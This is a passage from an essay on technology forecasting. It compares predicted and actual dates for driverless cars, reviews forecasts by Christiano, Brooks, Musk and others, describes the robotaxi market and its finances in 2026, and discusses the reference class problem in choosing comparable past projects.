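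Railways have automated more slowly. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since it opened in 1968, with a member of staff in the cab to work the doors and take over if necessary. Kobe in Japan opened a line with no staff on its trains in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Yet by 2018 fully automatic lines still made up less than a tenth of the world's metro track. Converting an old line usually requires new signalling, barriers along the platforms and long negotiations with unions.

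People also operated lifts and trains, but engineers could automate both without reproducing what an operator sees. They simplified the surroundings so that a simple machine could work in them. A lift moves up and down in a closed shaft. An automatic train runs on a track closed to other traffic, its control system tracks the position of every other train, and it can stop safely if anything goes wrong. A driverless car needs to perceive its surroundings because a city street is open to cyclists, delivery vans and children.

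Lifts and trains are therefore poor evidence about how long the driving software should take to develop, but better evidence about how long a working machine takes to become common. Automatic lifts took about 50 years, and driverless trains were still not common in 2018, 37 years after Kobe's line began running. Robotaxis may spread faster because they use existing roads and a company can add them one at a time. Even so, a forecast of when driverless cars will be everywhere should allow time for them to spread as well as for the engineering.

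### Confidence without a date

Machines have now done everything in the table of forecasts except Simon's "any work a man can do", and they also translate between languages and recognise objects in photographs. People who said in 1960 that a computer could match a human chess player or translator were right, even if their colleagues badly misjudged the date. So when people already perform a task, there is good reason to doubt anyone who says it is beyond machines. The list isn't quite a fair sample, though, because people also do household chores, which robots have been slow to learn.

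These cases are almost no help in predicting dates. If a company promises a machine in five years, applying the ratios in the table gives a range from one year to twenty or more.

Armstrong and Sotala offer a better way to judge a forecast date, which is to ask whether the remaining progress depends on "grind", meaning hard work and money, or on insight, meaning a new idea. People forecast grind fairly well because they have done similar work before, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. Engineers can't tell from watching a person do a task whether they still need a new idea to automate it.

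The same distinction explains why forecasts for the speech programme of 1971 did better than Dostert's. It also shows how little anyone can predict about when ideas will come. Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and suggested from its age that it would probably not be solved soon, but it was solved 14 years later.

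## Driverless-car forecasts and what happened

Forecasters have been setting dates for self-driving cars since before the Second World War, and most of those dates have passed. Companies missed nearly all of their public targets, but some sceptics were wrong too. Paul Christiano and Rodney Brooks recorded their forecasts in enough detail to follow over several years.

### Targets and results

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed visitors Futurama, a vast model of America in 1960. Its designer, Norman Bel Geddes, imagined motorways on which radio signals would keep cars a safe distance apart. The motorways arrived roughly on time, since Congress funded the interstate system in 1956, but Waymo did not begin offering the public driverless rides on motorways until November 2025.

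The table compares this forecast with later ones. Where a forecaster named only a year, the slip ratio uses the end of that year as the deadline. "At least" marks a forecast that had not come true by December 2026.

| Forecaster | Claim | What counts as success | Result | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's Futurama, 1939 | Cars will control themselves on motorways in 1960 | Public motorway rides with no driver | Waymo, November 2025 | 4.0 |
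| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, 2012 | Ordinary people will have access within five years | A driverless service open to the public | Waymo in Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Elon Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Teslas that drive themselves anywhere | Not yet | At least 5.5 |
| Anthony Foxx, 2016 | Driverless cars everywhere by 2021 | Cars in general use | Not yet | At least 2 |
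| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels, in high volume, for ride services in 2021 | The same | Ford closed the project in 2022 | None |
| Lyft, a ride-hailing company, 2016 | Most of its rides driverless within five years | More than half of Lyft rides | Not yet | At least 2 |
| GM, November 2017 | Commercial driverless rides at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Paid rides with nobody at the wheel | San Francisco, June 2022 | 2.2 |
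| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | A million Teslas working as robotaxis | About 1,300 | At least 4.5 |
| Paul Christiano, 2016 | Even odds on ten US cities by July 2023 | A ride service open to the public | February 2026 | 1.4 |
| Paul Christiano, July 2023 | Ten large US cities in 2.5 years | The same | February 2026 | 1.0 |

Several of these results depend on how the forecasts' terms are defined. In April 2017 Waymo invited families around Phoenix to ride in its cars for free, with a test driver at the wheel. If that counts as access, Brin's forecast came true on time. GM's ratio is generous because its subsidiary Cruise carried its first paying passengers only at night and in part of San Francisco, which was hardly a service at scale. Ford has no ratio because it abandoned the project.

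Without Ford, nine ratios remain, and four of them are minimums. The median is between 2 and 4, depending on when the forecasts by Foxx and Lyft come true, if they ever do. The table has the same bias towards memorable misses as the chess and translation table, and it also mixes modest claims with sweeping ones. Forecasts of a service in particular cities, apart from GM's, have ratios between 1.0 and 1.6. None of the claims about cars everywhere, or a million of them, has come true so far.

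Two rows of the table are Musk's forecasts, and he made many others. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2020 he expected the basic functions of Level 5 that year. In January 2021 he was highly confident that the car would drive more reliably than a person by December, and a year later he said he would be shocked if it did not do so that year. In October 2024 he promised that owners in Texas and California could let their cars drive unsupervised in 2025. His expected date moved back by about a year every year, much as fusion's did in the 2000s, but it was always one or two years away, while fusion's was thirty.

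Tesla's smaller targets slipped as well. Brooks (2026) records in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Musk promised 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, then said a month later that Tesla would double its fleet there, to about 60. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla says customers may receive the Cybercab, a two-seat car without steering wheel or pedals, by the end of 2026, a few weeks from now, but he points out that they would have no way to use it.

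### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers could take over. Their example of a task safe from automation was a driver's left turn across oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge the speed of other cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what everyone will do next. They wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce the driver's behavior.

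Events in 2004 seemed to support them. The US Defense Department's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered about seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. But five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and six teams completed a mock city course with other traffic in 2007. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people ready to take over.

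Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their forecast has no slip ratio. They were wrong because they assumed programmers would have to write the rules. Engineers instead trained networks on examples, so nobody had to state the rules for a left turn. But they were right that the turn was hard. In 2018, 14 years after the book, The Information reported that Waymo's vans still had trouble with left turns in the suburbs of Phoenix.

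Steven Shladover, who had worked on automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, for decades, wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075. He said they could arrive sooner, but not by much. It is too early to judge that forecast, since Waymo's cars still drive only in mapped areas. Waymo's service does not contradict it, because Shladover expected restricted forms of automation much earlier.

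Vaclav Smil's 2023 book on failed inventions also gives no date for driverless cars. When it came out, people in Phoenix had been able to hail one for more than two years. Smil's doubts that driverless cars will replace human drivers everywhere remain reasonable. Like those of many sceptics, though, they are hard to score, because without a date there is no set time to check them.

### Christiano's bets

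In early 2016 Christiano bet, at even odds, that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He reasoned that seven years is a long time, and that people seemed too sure the technology's current limits would last.

His confidence fell as the deadline approached: he gave a 60% chance in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and less than 50% by 2018. He conceded in July 2023. He thought the service in Phoenix was the only one that clearly met the terms, and that San Francisco was close. Some of his readers counted more cities, because Cruise was also running small services in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix and had announced others. But many riders could use Cruise in San Francisco only between 10pm and 5am, and only in half the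 city. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Christiano then gave a new median estimate of 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, which put the date at late January 2026. He also said he would take even odds on July 2028.

Waymo reached ten markets on 24 February 2026, when it added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026)). TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists the other six as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Orlando is not among the 50 largest US cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo's Bay Area service covers it, so Waymo still operates in ten of the 50.

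The 2016 bet allowed about 7.3 years and the event took about 9.9, a slip ratio of 1.4. The true ratio is a little higher, because a 60% chance implies a median slightly before July 2023. The 2023 estimate allowed 2.5 years and the event took just under 2.6, a ratio of 1.0.

Those ratios depend on a loose reading of "a member of the public can hail". In the four new cities, Waymo at first invited selected people who had downloaded the app, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026). It opened the service to everyone in Dallas on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and dropped the waiting list in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. With San Francisco, San Jose, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, that makes ten cities open to everyone, though Tampa is only just among the largest 50. On this stricter reading, the ratios are about 1.4 for the bet and 1.3 for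 the later estimate. However, riders in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber and may get a human driver.

Some of Christiano's bets had a stricter condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, allowing for bad weather. His median forecast for that was 3.5 years, or January 2027. It will almost certainly take longer. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reports that the Texas services began in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, while the city of Houston covers about 640.

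Christiano lost the original bets, but it is less clear how bad his forecast was. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Christiano's 60% scores 0.36, and a 10% forecast would have scored 0.01. If the deadline had been three years later, in July 2026, the same 10% would have scored 0.81. On a single yes-or-no question with one deadline, the better score goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, and here moving the deadline by three years reverses who that is.

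In hindsight Christiano thought he should have given 30–40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The technology and the law were ready enough by 2023 that how quickly cities opened depended on chance events such as the pandemic, which set ride-hailing back. The ten cities came two and a half years after the deadline rather than decades, which supports his view.

### Whether experts were optimistic

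Christiano disputes the usual account that everyone in the field was wildly optimistic. Most of the people he consulted in technology companies and universities thought a 50% chance of driverless cars in 2023 was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars told him that figure seemed crazy. He attributes the impression of optimism to vague headlines, Musk, and company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify.

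His sample is informal and probably leans towards doubters, because people who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him. Surveys from the period are better evidence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various tasks. The median answer for driving a truck was 2027. If the typical researcher thought the chance would reach 50% only in 2027, they gave less than 50% for 2023, as Christiano claimed.

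That survey asked about trucks, and most respondents did not build vehicles. Their forecast still looks fairly good. In 2025 Aurora, a driverless-truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

Some experts were less cautious. In 2012 the engineers' association IEEE said that, according to its expert members, driverless cars could make up as much as 75% of cars on the road by 2040. Both this forecast and the truck survey allowed more time than the executives did.

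More industry leaders committed themselves to dates than Christiano suggests, so the executives' optimism was not just an impression created by headlines. Brooks lists 20 dated predictions that named senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had target dates up to and including 2025, and by his count none of them came true, even late. He judges them strictly, and at least Brin's five-year forecast could pass on a looser reading.

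Both accounts can be true if they describe different people. Researchers with nothing to sell expected driverless cars in the late 2020s or later, while executives who were raising money or trying to support a share price promised them around 2020. Judging experts by the executives' targets makes the field look more overoptimistic than it was.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his eighth annual review on 1 January 2026. He concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall, although many people had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. The table gives his main predictions about driverless cars that were still worth following, and their status in December 2026.

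| Prediction made in 2018 | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Ten markets in February 2026, but nobody drives the cars privately |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis that collect and drop off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Arguably San Francisco, since 2024 |
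| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a substantial area | 2027 (and by 2031) | None has |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | None |

The second prediction looks likely to hold. Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove it wrong, and in October it listed 15 cities it planned to add.

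The third prediction seems to be his clearest miss. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he did not mark the prediction wrong, because remote workers help the cars. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing", meaning things that appear to have happened but not in the way everyone expected.

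An obvious complaint about this record is that its definitions shift. The 2018 prediction covers where the cars collect passengers and does not mention remote help. Brooks brought in remote help after Cruise admitted in 2023 that people intervened in a few percent of its driving. He also says that Level 4 does not allow such help, but SAE International's scale permits remote advice.

Brooks replies that the companies changed the definition first. He says that in 2018 people took "self-driving car" to mean one that needed no human input after being told where to go, and many expected to own one. Now, he says, the term means a taxi service supported by staff. He has a point about private cars. The taxis also do not always stop where a passenger wants. Few of the two dozen Waymo rides he took in 2025 ended at his door.

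A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports his concern about the staff. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day and sent more requests than the staff could answer, so they blocked junctions while they waited. Human taxi drivers don't depend on a shared remote staff in this way.

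However, his estimate of how much help the cars need was probably too high. He reported a belief that they call on a human every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, which is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. The count may leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving, so the true rate could be higher. But the companies had refused to give Senator Markey any figure, and this one makes it hard to describe the cars as remotely driven.

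A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner than predicted, so a long run of correct ones is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and he now calls that far too optimistic because their share was under 9% in 2025. The prediction is still literally correct, and would be even if electric cars never reached 30%. Brooks deserves credit for marking himself down, but it means he sometimes scores the literal words and sometimes the expectation behind them.

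His newer predictions are riskier. In 2025 he wrote that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would decide whether self-driving cars succeed in America, and that "no one else matters". In January 2026 he added that Tesla was not on its way to running a real service and was years from deploying a car without a steering wheel. By December Tesla was running such cars in Austin and Dallas.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

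Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Hong (2026), *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The estimates Brooks cites for August 2025 add up to about 1,800 cars, so the fleet has slightly more than doubled in 14 months and has to grow fivefold in the next 14 to meet that target.

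In 2018 Waymo announced that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for it in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. The first were to join the fleet in 2020. Even if Waymo meets its new target, it will have taken nearly ten years to reach a fleet size it once hoped to reach in about four.

The service operates in many cities, but about two-thirds of its cars are in three markets. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Denver, San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa have a few dozen each.

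In February Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week, and said it was on track for over a million a week by the end of the year. It will probably fall short of that. Hubbard puts its Californian rides at about 357,000 a week in September, a record. California has about 55% of the fleet, so if cars elsewhere were just as busy, the national total would be about 650,000 a week. Herger's higher estimate of four million rides a month seems to come from counting all of California's rides as San Francisco area rides and then scaling up.

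Growth in California has also slowed. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter, 53% more than a year before but 3% fewer than in the second quarter. Hubbard links the summer dip to Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Weekly rides in September were only about 8% above the previous peak in April.

Tesla drives far fewer driverless miles than Waymo but is growing faster. Its driverless mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In the week ending 18 October its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard, while Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week there in the spring, and Musk said the race "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the comparison sets Tesla's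 best week against a figure four months old. Across the country Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, seven times the 558,000 Tesla drove in its best week.

In early December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes miles driven with a monitor aboard. If it does not, Tesla's cars must have averaged about 700,000 miles a week since early September, well above their best week up to mid-October. That is possible for a fleet growing this quickly, but the total may well include supervised driving. Most of the 1,300 or so cars are in Texas and Florida, which regulate driverless cars lightly, and some areas have few of them. When Tesla enlarged its Houston zone in October, it had 34 cars to cover it (Lambert 2026, *Tesla makes another joke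 of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

At the start of the year, Brooks ranked Zoox a very distant second to Waymo and ahead of Tesla, whose service he did not consider truly operational. Zoox was then giving free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

Chinese companies have come about as far as Waymo. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service in Wuhan and other cities, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and more than 250,000 a week that October. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, or about 290,000 a week on average. Two smaller Chinese firms, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had several hundred robotaxis by then, and WeRide was also operating in Abu Dhabi. American forecasters rarely mentioned these companies. Two countries reached large driverless services within a few years of each other, which suggests that the technology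 as a whole had matured, and that Waymo was not simply an exceptional company.

### Companies that gave up, and regulators

Most of the companies that set the early targets have left the business. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020, and Lyft sold its own to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in 2022. Apple cancelled its car project in 2024. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

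The exits of Ford, Lyft, Uber and GM, taken alone, would suggest that the sceptics were right, while Waymo's record, taken alone, would suggest that the optimists were merely early. Brooks argued that if both Waymo and Zoox failed, no one else could raise enough money to continue and the idea would stall for years, however well the technology worked. Tesla's growth and the Chinese fleets make such a stall less likely than it was in January.

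Regulators have slowed companies more often than they have stopped them. Their most consequential decision was California's suspension of Cruise's permits in October 2023, after the company withheld details of how its car had dragged a pedestrian. In October 2025 the federal road safety agency opened an inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave near stopped school buses, and another into Teslas that ran red lights while using the company's driver-assistance software. It opened another in January 2026, after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. None of these inquiries had ended Waymo's service by December, and in August California's utilities commission approved a large extension of its territory, including San Diego and Sacramento.

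Waymo's cars could drive in many cities before the company had permission, staff and depots there. Forecasting when a service will open therefore means predicting budgets and officials' decisions as well as what the technology can do.

### Whether the service pays

Alphabet, which owns Waymo, does not report Waymo's results separately. It includes them in a division called Other Bets, which also sells internet services. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and lost $2.05 billion, according to Hong, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier.

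These figures include other businesses, so they give only a rough picture of Waymo. The division's revenue rose by only 8% in a year when Waymo's Californian rides rose by half, so either the other businesses shrank or Waymo earned less per ride. Waymo would have lost roughly $280 per ride if the whole loss were its own and it gave about 7.4 million rides in the quarter (an estimate again scaled up from California). Most of that would be the cost of developing the software and starting service in new cities, which a company can spread over more rides as it grows.

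The cost of the rides themselves matters more, because growth does not reduce it in the same way. Brooks put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year at the start of 2026. At 400,000 rides a week, that is about $17 a ride. In California each car gives at most 24 rides a day, so a car might bring in around $400 a day, or $150,000 a year. That may well cover the car, its electricity and its cleaning, but outsiders cannot tell because Waymo does not publish those costs.

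Removing the driver also removes less of the cost than early forecasts implied. Waymo employs remote staff and depot workers, and Brooks reports that it pays people about $20 through an app to close a door that a passenger has left open. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. California's air regulator estimated the share for ride-hailing drivers at 38.5% in 2018. Waymo's share may have risen because it added cars faster than customers or sent empty cars to prepare new areas, in which case it should fall again.

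Investors, betting that the losses will end, put $16 billion into Waymo in February at a valuation of $126 billion. Lenders were more careful in October, when Waymo took its first loan, of $5 billion. The interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina (2026), *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. That margin alone costs Waymo about $260 million a year, or three-quarters of its yearly revenue at the start of 2026.

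Pony.ai reported in November 2025 that its newest cars were covering their running costs in Guangzhou, with about 23 rides each per day. The claim applies to one city and excludes research and head-office costs, and Pony.ai as a whole was still losing money. Unlike Concorde, robotaxis have plenty of customers, but no robotaxi company has yet shown a profit.

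## Which past projects to compare with, and how much weight they deserve

A robotaxi is a car, a software product, a taxi and an expensive engineering project, and each category has its own history of projects that arrived earlier or later than forecast. A forecaster has to choose one of those histories or combine several, and the choice can move the expected date by decades.

### One case, many classes

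In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how likely an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis was to live to sixty-one. An insurer could look up what share of Englishmen of fifty live that long, or what share of people with tuberculosis do. The two rates are very different, and the man belongs to both groups. Venn pointed out that everything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the **reference class problem**.

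A narrower comparison group resembles the case more closely but has fewer members. A forecast for a particular Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis could use only others who fit that description, but with enough added details he would be the only member of the group. Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. They fit very well into a group of privately funded machines that do a dangerous job people already do on public streets, but that group has hardly any other members.

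Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only definitions of probability as a frequency within a group, as many philosophers thought, but also rival definitions, at least those informative enough to guide decisions. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. A fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis has one chance of reaching sixty-one given his age and nationality, and another given his disease, and the two do not conflict. Similarly, a sceptic can be right that ambitious engineering projects usually run late while a critic is right that machines usually learn to do what people do. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question open, since an insurer still has to set one price for the man.

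The philosopher James Franklin suggests grouping cases by the features that affect the outcome. A house valuer compares houses with the same number of bathrooms but ignores the owners' eye colour, because it doesn't affect the price. To apply this to driverless cars, a forecaster would need enough past projects to see whether the slip ratio differs for tasks that people can already do. The forecasts for chess, speech and Go are too few to show this.

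A University of Kent blog post describes the legal scholar Edward Cheng's 2009 proposal that courts use a statistical rule, Akaike's information criterion, to choose between reference classes. The rule scores each way of dividing past cases by how well it fits their outcomes, with a penalty for complexity. Without the penalty, the finest division would always score best, because dividing cases more finely always improves the fit. Flyvbjerg's collection of road and rail projects is large enough for this test, but the sceptics cite too few disappointing projects to use it.

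*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that choosing a comparison group gets easier when someone makes many predictions at once, though statistics alone still cannot settle the choice for an individual case. A bank that predicts thousands of loan defaults can find out which groupings work. Driverless-car forecasters are predicting the arrival of one technology, so they get little of this help.

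### What people mean by an outside view

A sceptic can call the fusion comparison an outside view, which makes it sound as well tested as Flyvbjerg's method. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people now use the phrase for almost anything. He drew his examples from memories of hundreds of conversations. Some speakers meant a count of similar cases, but others were extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting an estimate for a suspected bias, or distrusting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts does not support the other practices.

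Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because it can use fewer and less similar cases. By that description, the comparison with fusion, the Shuttle and Concorde is an analogy, and so is the critics' comparison with chess. Doubling the time a company says it needs because "things take longer than people expect" is a bias correction, and the factor of two is a guess unless someone has measured how far companies usually miss such dates.

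He was reacting to a remark that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen very advanced AI arrive. He thought this was backwards, because an outside view works best when there are many past cases. The same point applies to driverless cars in 2016. Nobody had yet opened a driverless taxi service, which made the outside view tempting but left few past cases to base it on.

Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using the phrase "outside view". One reviewer replied that people misuse the word "truth" too, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another reader kept the terms because they mark a real difference between studying patterns in past outcomes and studying how something works. Asking speakers what they mean seems sufficient here. A sceptic who claims to take the outside view should be able to say how many cases he counted and how he found them.

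### How a list of failures forms

In 2018 the blogger Mark Palko asked for examples of prominent goals that proved far harder than people had expected around 1970. He started with fusion reactors, artificial intelligence, the war on cancer and the artificial heart, which an American programme of 1964 aimed to put into a patient by the end of the decade. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the request in *We’re putting together a list of big, high profile goals* and added psychotherapy, Keynesian economics and others.

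Both men noticed that a long run of success had come before each disappointment. People thought most of the progress was still ahead when most of it had already happened. Palko suspects that victory over polio made cancer look beatable, and he notes that engineers needed only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor that could power a submarine. If that history encouraged the early hopes for fusion, the optimists were also reasoning from a past project, and their reference class of one, nuclear fission, misled them.

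Palko asked only for failures, and choosing cases that way can badly distort a forecast. Suppose ten projects have slip ratios of 0.8, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.5, 4 and 6, with a median of 1.5. If people remember only the worst three, the median rises to 4, and a five-year promise appears to mean a 20-year wait instead of seven and a half years.

One of Gelman's readers objected that for every goal that had gone slowly, another had gone much faster. He gave the examples of computer chips, which kept improving exponentially for about 50 years when people had expected perhaps five, and farming, which fed billions of extra people. Palko answered that people had expected exponential growth in computing since 1965, and that farm yields had risen no faster than during the green revolution after the war. The reader replied that in 1970 most people thought the easy gains in farming were over.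 He seems right about that, since *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller, had forecast mass starvation in the 1970s.

Some technologies on the 2018 list have since arrived, so it should not be read as a list of things that never happen. Readers nominated cheap solar power, gene therapy and the simulation of protein folding. Solar panels now supply some of the world's cheapest electricity, and in late 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, which one reader had cited as still incurable. The reader who nominated protein folding had predicted in 1995 that it would take ten years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of most test proteins accurately, though it learned from known structures and did not simulate the folding. If that counts, his slip ratio is 2.5.

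Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI research institute, collected overly pessimistic forecasts in *Overconfident Pessimism*. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone expecting power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor nine years later, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, a slip ratio of 0.04. The mathematician George Polya thought nobody would ever build a machine that could draw probabilistic conclusions, but computer scientists built such machines within a few decades.

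Muehlhauser thinks Wright could not see how to solve the problem and took his ignorance as a sign that the solution was far away. Someone who knows little about a technology should widen the range of dates in both directions. This warning is useful for sceptics, but Muehlhauser's list of examples has the same flaw as Palko's. One reader called the examples cherry-picked, and another asked how anyone could diagnose overconfidence without counting the pessimists who were right. Muehlhauser accepted part of this criticism and withdrew his claim that scientists he had spoken to were overconfident, because he did not know how their other predictions had turned out.

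A fairer reference class selects forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Agrawal, Mack and colleagues systematically reviewed the dates that companies, governments and researchers had predicted for driverless cars over about a decade. A search like this also finds forgettable forecasts. But published forecasts have their own weaknesses. TRB's *Realistic Timing Estimates for Automated Vehicle Implementation* warns that most writing about the future effects of automated vehicles assumes they will become dominant and goes straight to the consequences.

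### Public works, car parts and smartphones

The table applies the delays in several groups of past projects to the same promise, that a service will open in five years. The transport and dam figures are average delays cited by Cantarelli and colleagues. The figure for fusion, the Shuttle and Concorde is the median of four ratios of actual to forecast time: 1.5 for the Shuttle's first launch, about 2 for Concorde's entry into service, about 3 for laser ignition and at least 3.5 for Bhabha's forecast of fusion electricity.

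| Class of past cases | Slip ratio | Five years becomes | Main weakness as a guide to driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport projects | 1.23 | 6 years | Builders already know how to make a road |
| Hydroelectric dams | 1.74 | 9 years | Known technology, though each site differs |
| Fusion, the Shuttle and Concorde | 2.5 | 12.5 years | Few cases, chosen because they disappointed |
| Chess, speech, Go and similar tasks | 0.2 to 4 | 1 to 20 years | Mistakes harm nobody, and the range is too wide to use |

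Fusion, the Shuttle and Concorde match driverless cars better in novelty than public works do, and worse in almost everything else.

Todd Litman, a transport analyst in Canada, compares driverless technology with earlier features that carmakers have added to cars, a comparison that none of the sceptics mentioned. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) objects that optimists reason from digital cameras, smartphones and personal computers, which people replace every few years and which seldom kill anyone when they fail. Many of those optimists also have money in the industry. Cars cost more, last longer and face stricter regulation, so he expects driverless technology to spread as slowly as earlier car technology did.

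| Feature | Years from first sale to saturation | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gearbox | 50 (1940s to 1990s) | 90% in the US, 50% worldwide |
| Airbags | 25 (1973 to 1998) | 100%, because US law requires them |
| Navigation systems | More than 30 (from 1985) | Probably over 80% |
| Hybrid engines | More than 25 (from the 1990s) | About 4% so far |
| Paid services such as remote unlocking | 15 | 5–10% |

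Litman assumes that people can buy a Level 5 car by the late 2020s. On that basis, he expects half of new cars to be driverless by about 2045 and half of all cars on the road by about 2060. His decade-by-decade figures are slightly slower, at 20–40% of sales in the 2040s. The fleet changes much more slowly than sales because cars last a long time. For most travel to be driverless by 2045, nearly every car made after 2035 would have to be driverless, and owners would have to scrap many conventional cars that still worked.

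This class measures how long a finished product takes to spread. It gives no slip ratio, because Litman does not record what anyone forecast for airbags or gearboxes. The spans also depend on the start and end dates he chooses. He counts more than 100 years for electric cars because he starts in the late 1800s, but starting from the improved models of the 1990s would give about 30 so far. The airbag reached every new car because Congress required it, so its 25 years are weak evidence of how fast a feature that buyers can refuse would spread.

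Robotaxis avoid part of the delay. A taxi company does not have to wait for households to replace their cars, and it drives each car more. At their pace in the spring, Waymo's cars each cover some 50,000 miles a year, while Litman estimates that a new private car covers about 15,000 in its first year. Even allowing for empty trips, robotaxis account for a far larger share of travel than of cars. Litman himself expects taxis, long-distance lorries and buses to become driverless first.

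The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter in its yearly review of electric cars, also separates the two markets. Driverless taxis already run commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, while Level 5 cars are "not currently in sight". Litman's comparison class is therefore a reasonable guide to when most private cars will drive themselves, but a poor guide to when a city will get its first driverless taxi.

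### Experiments with analogies

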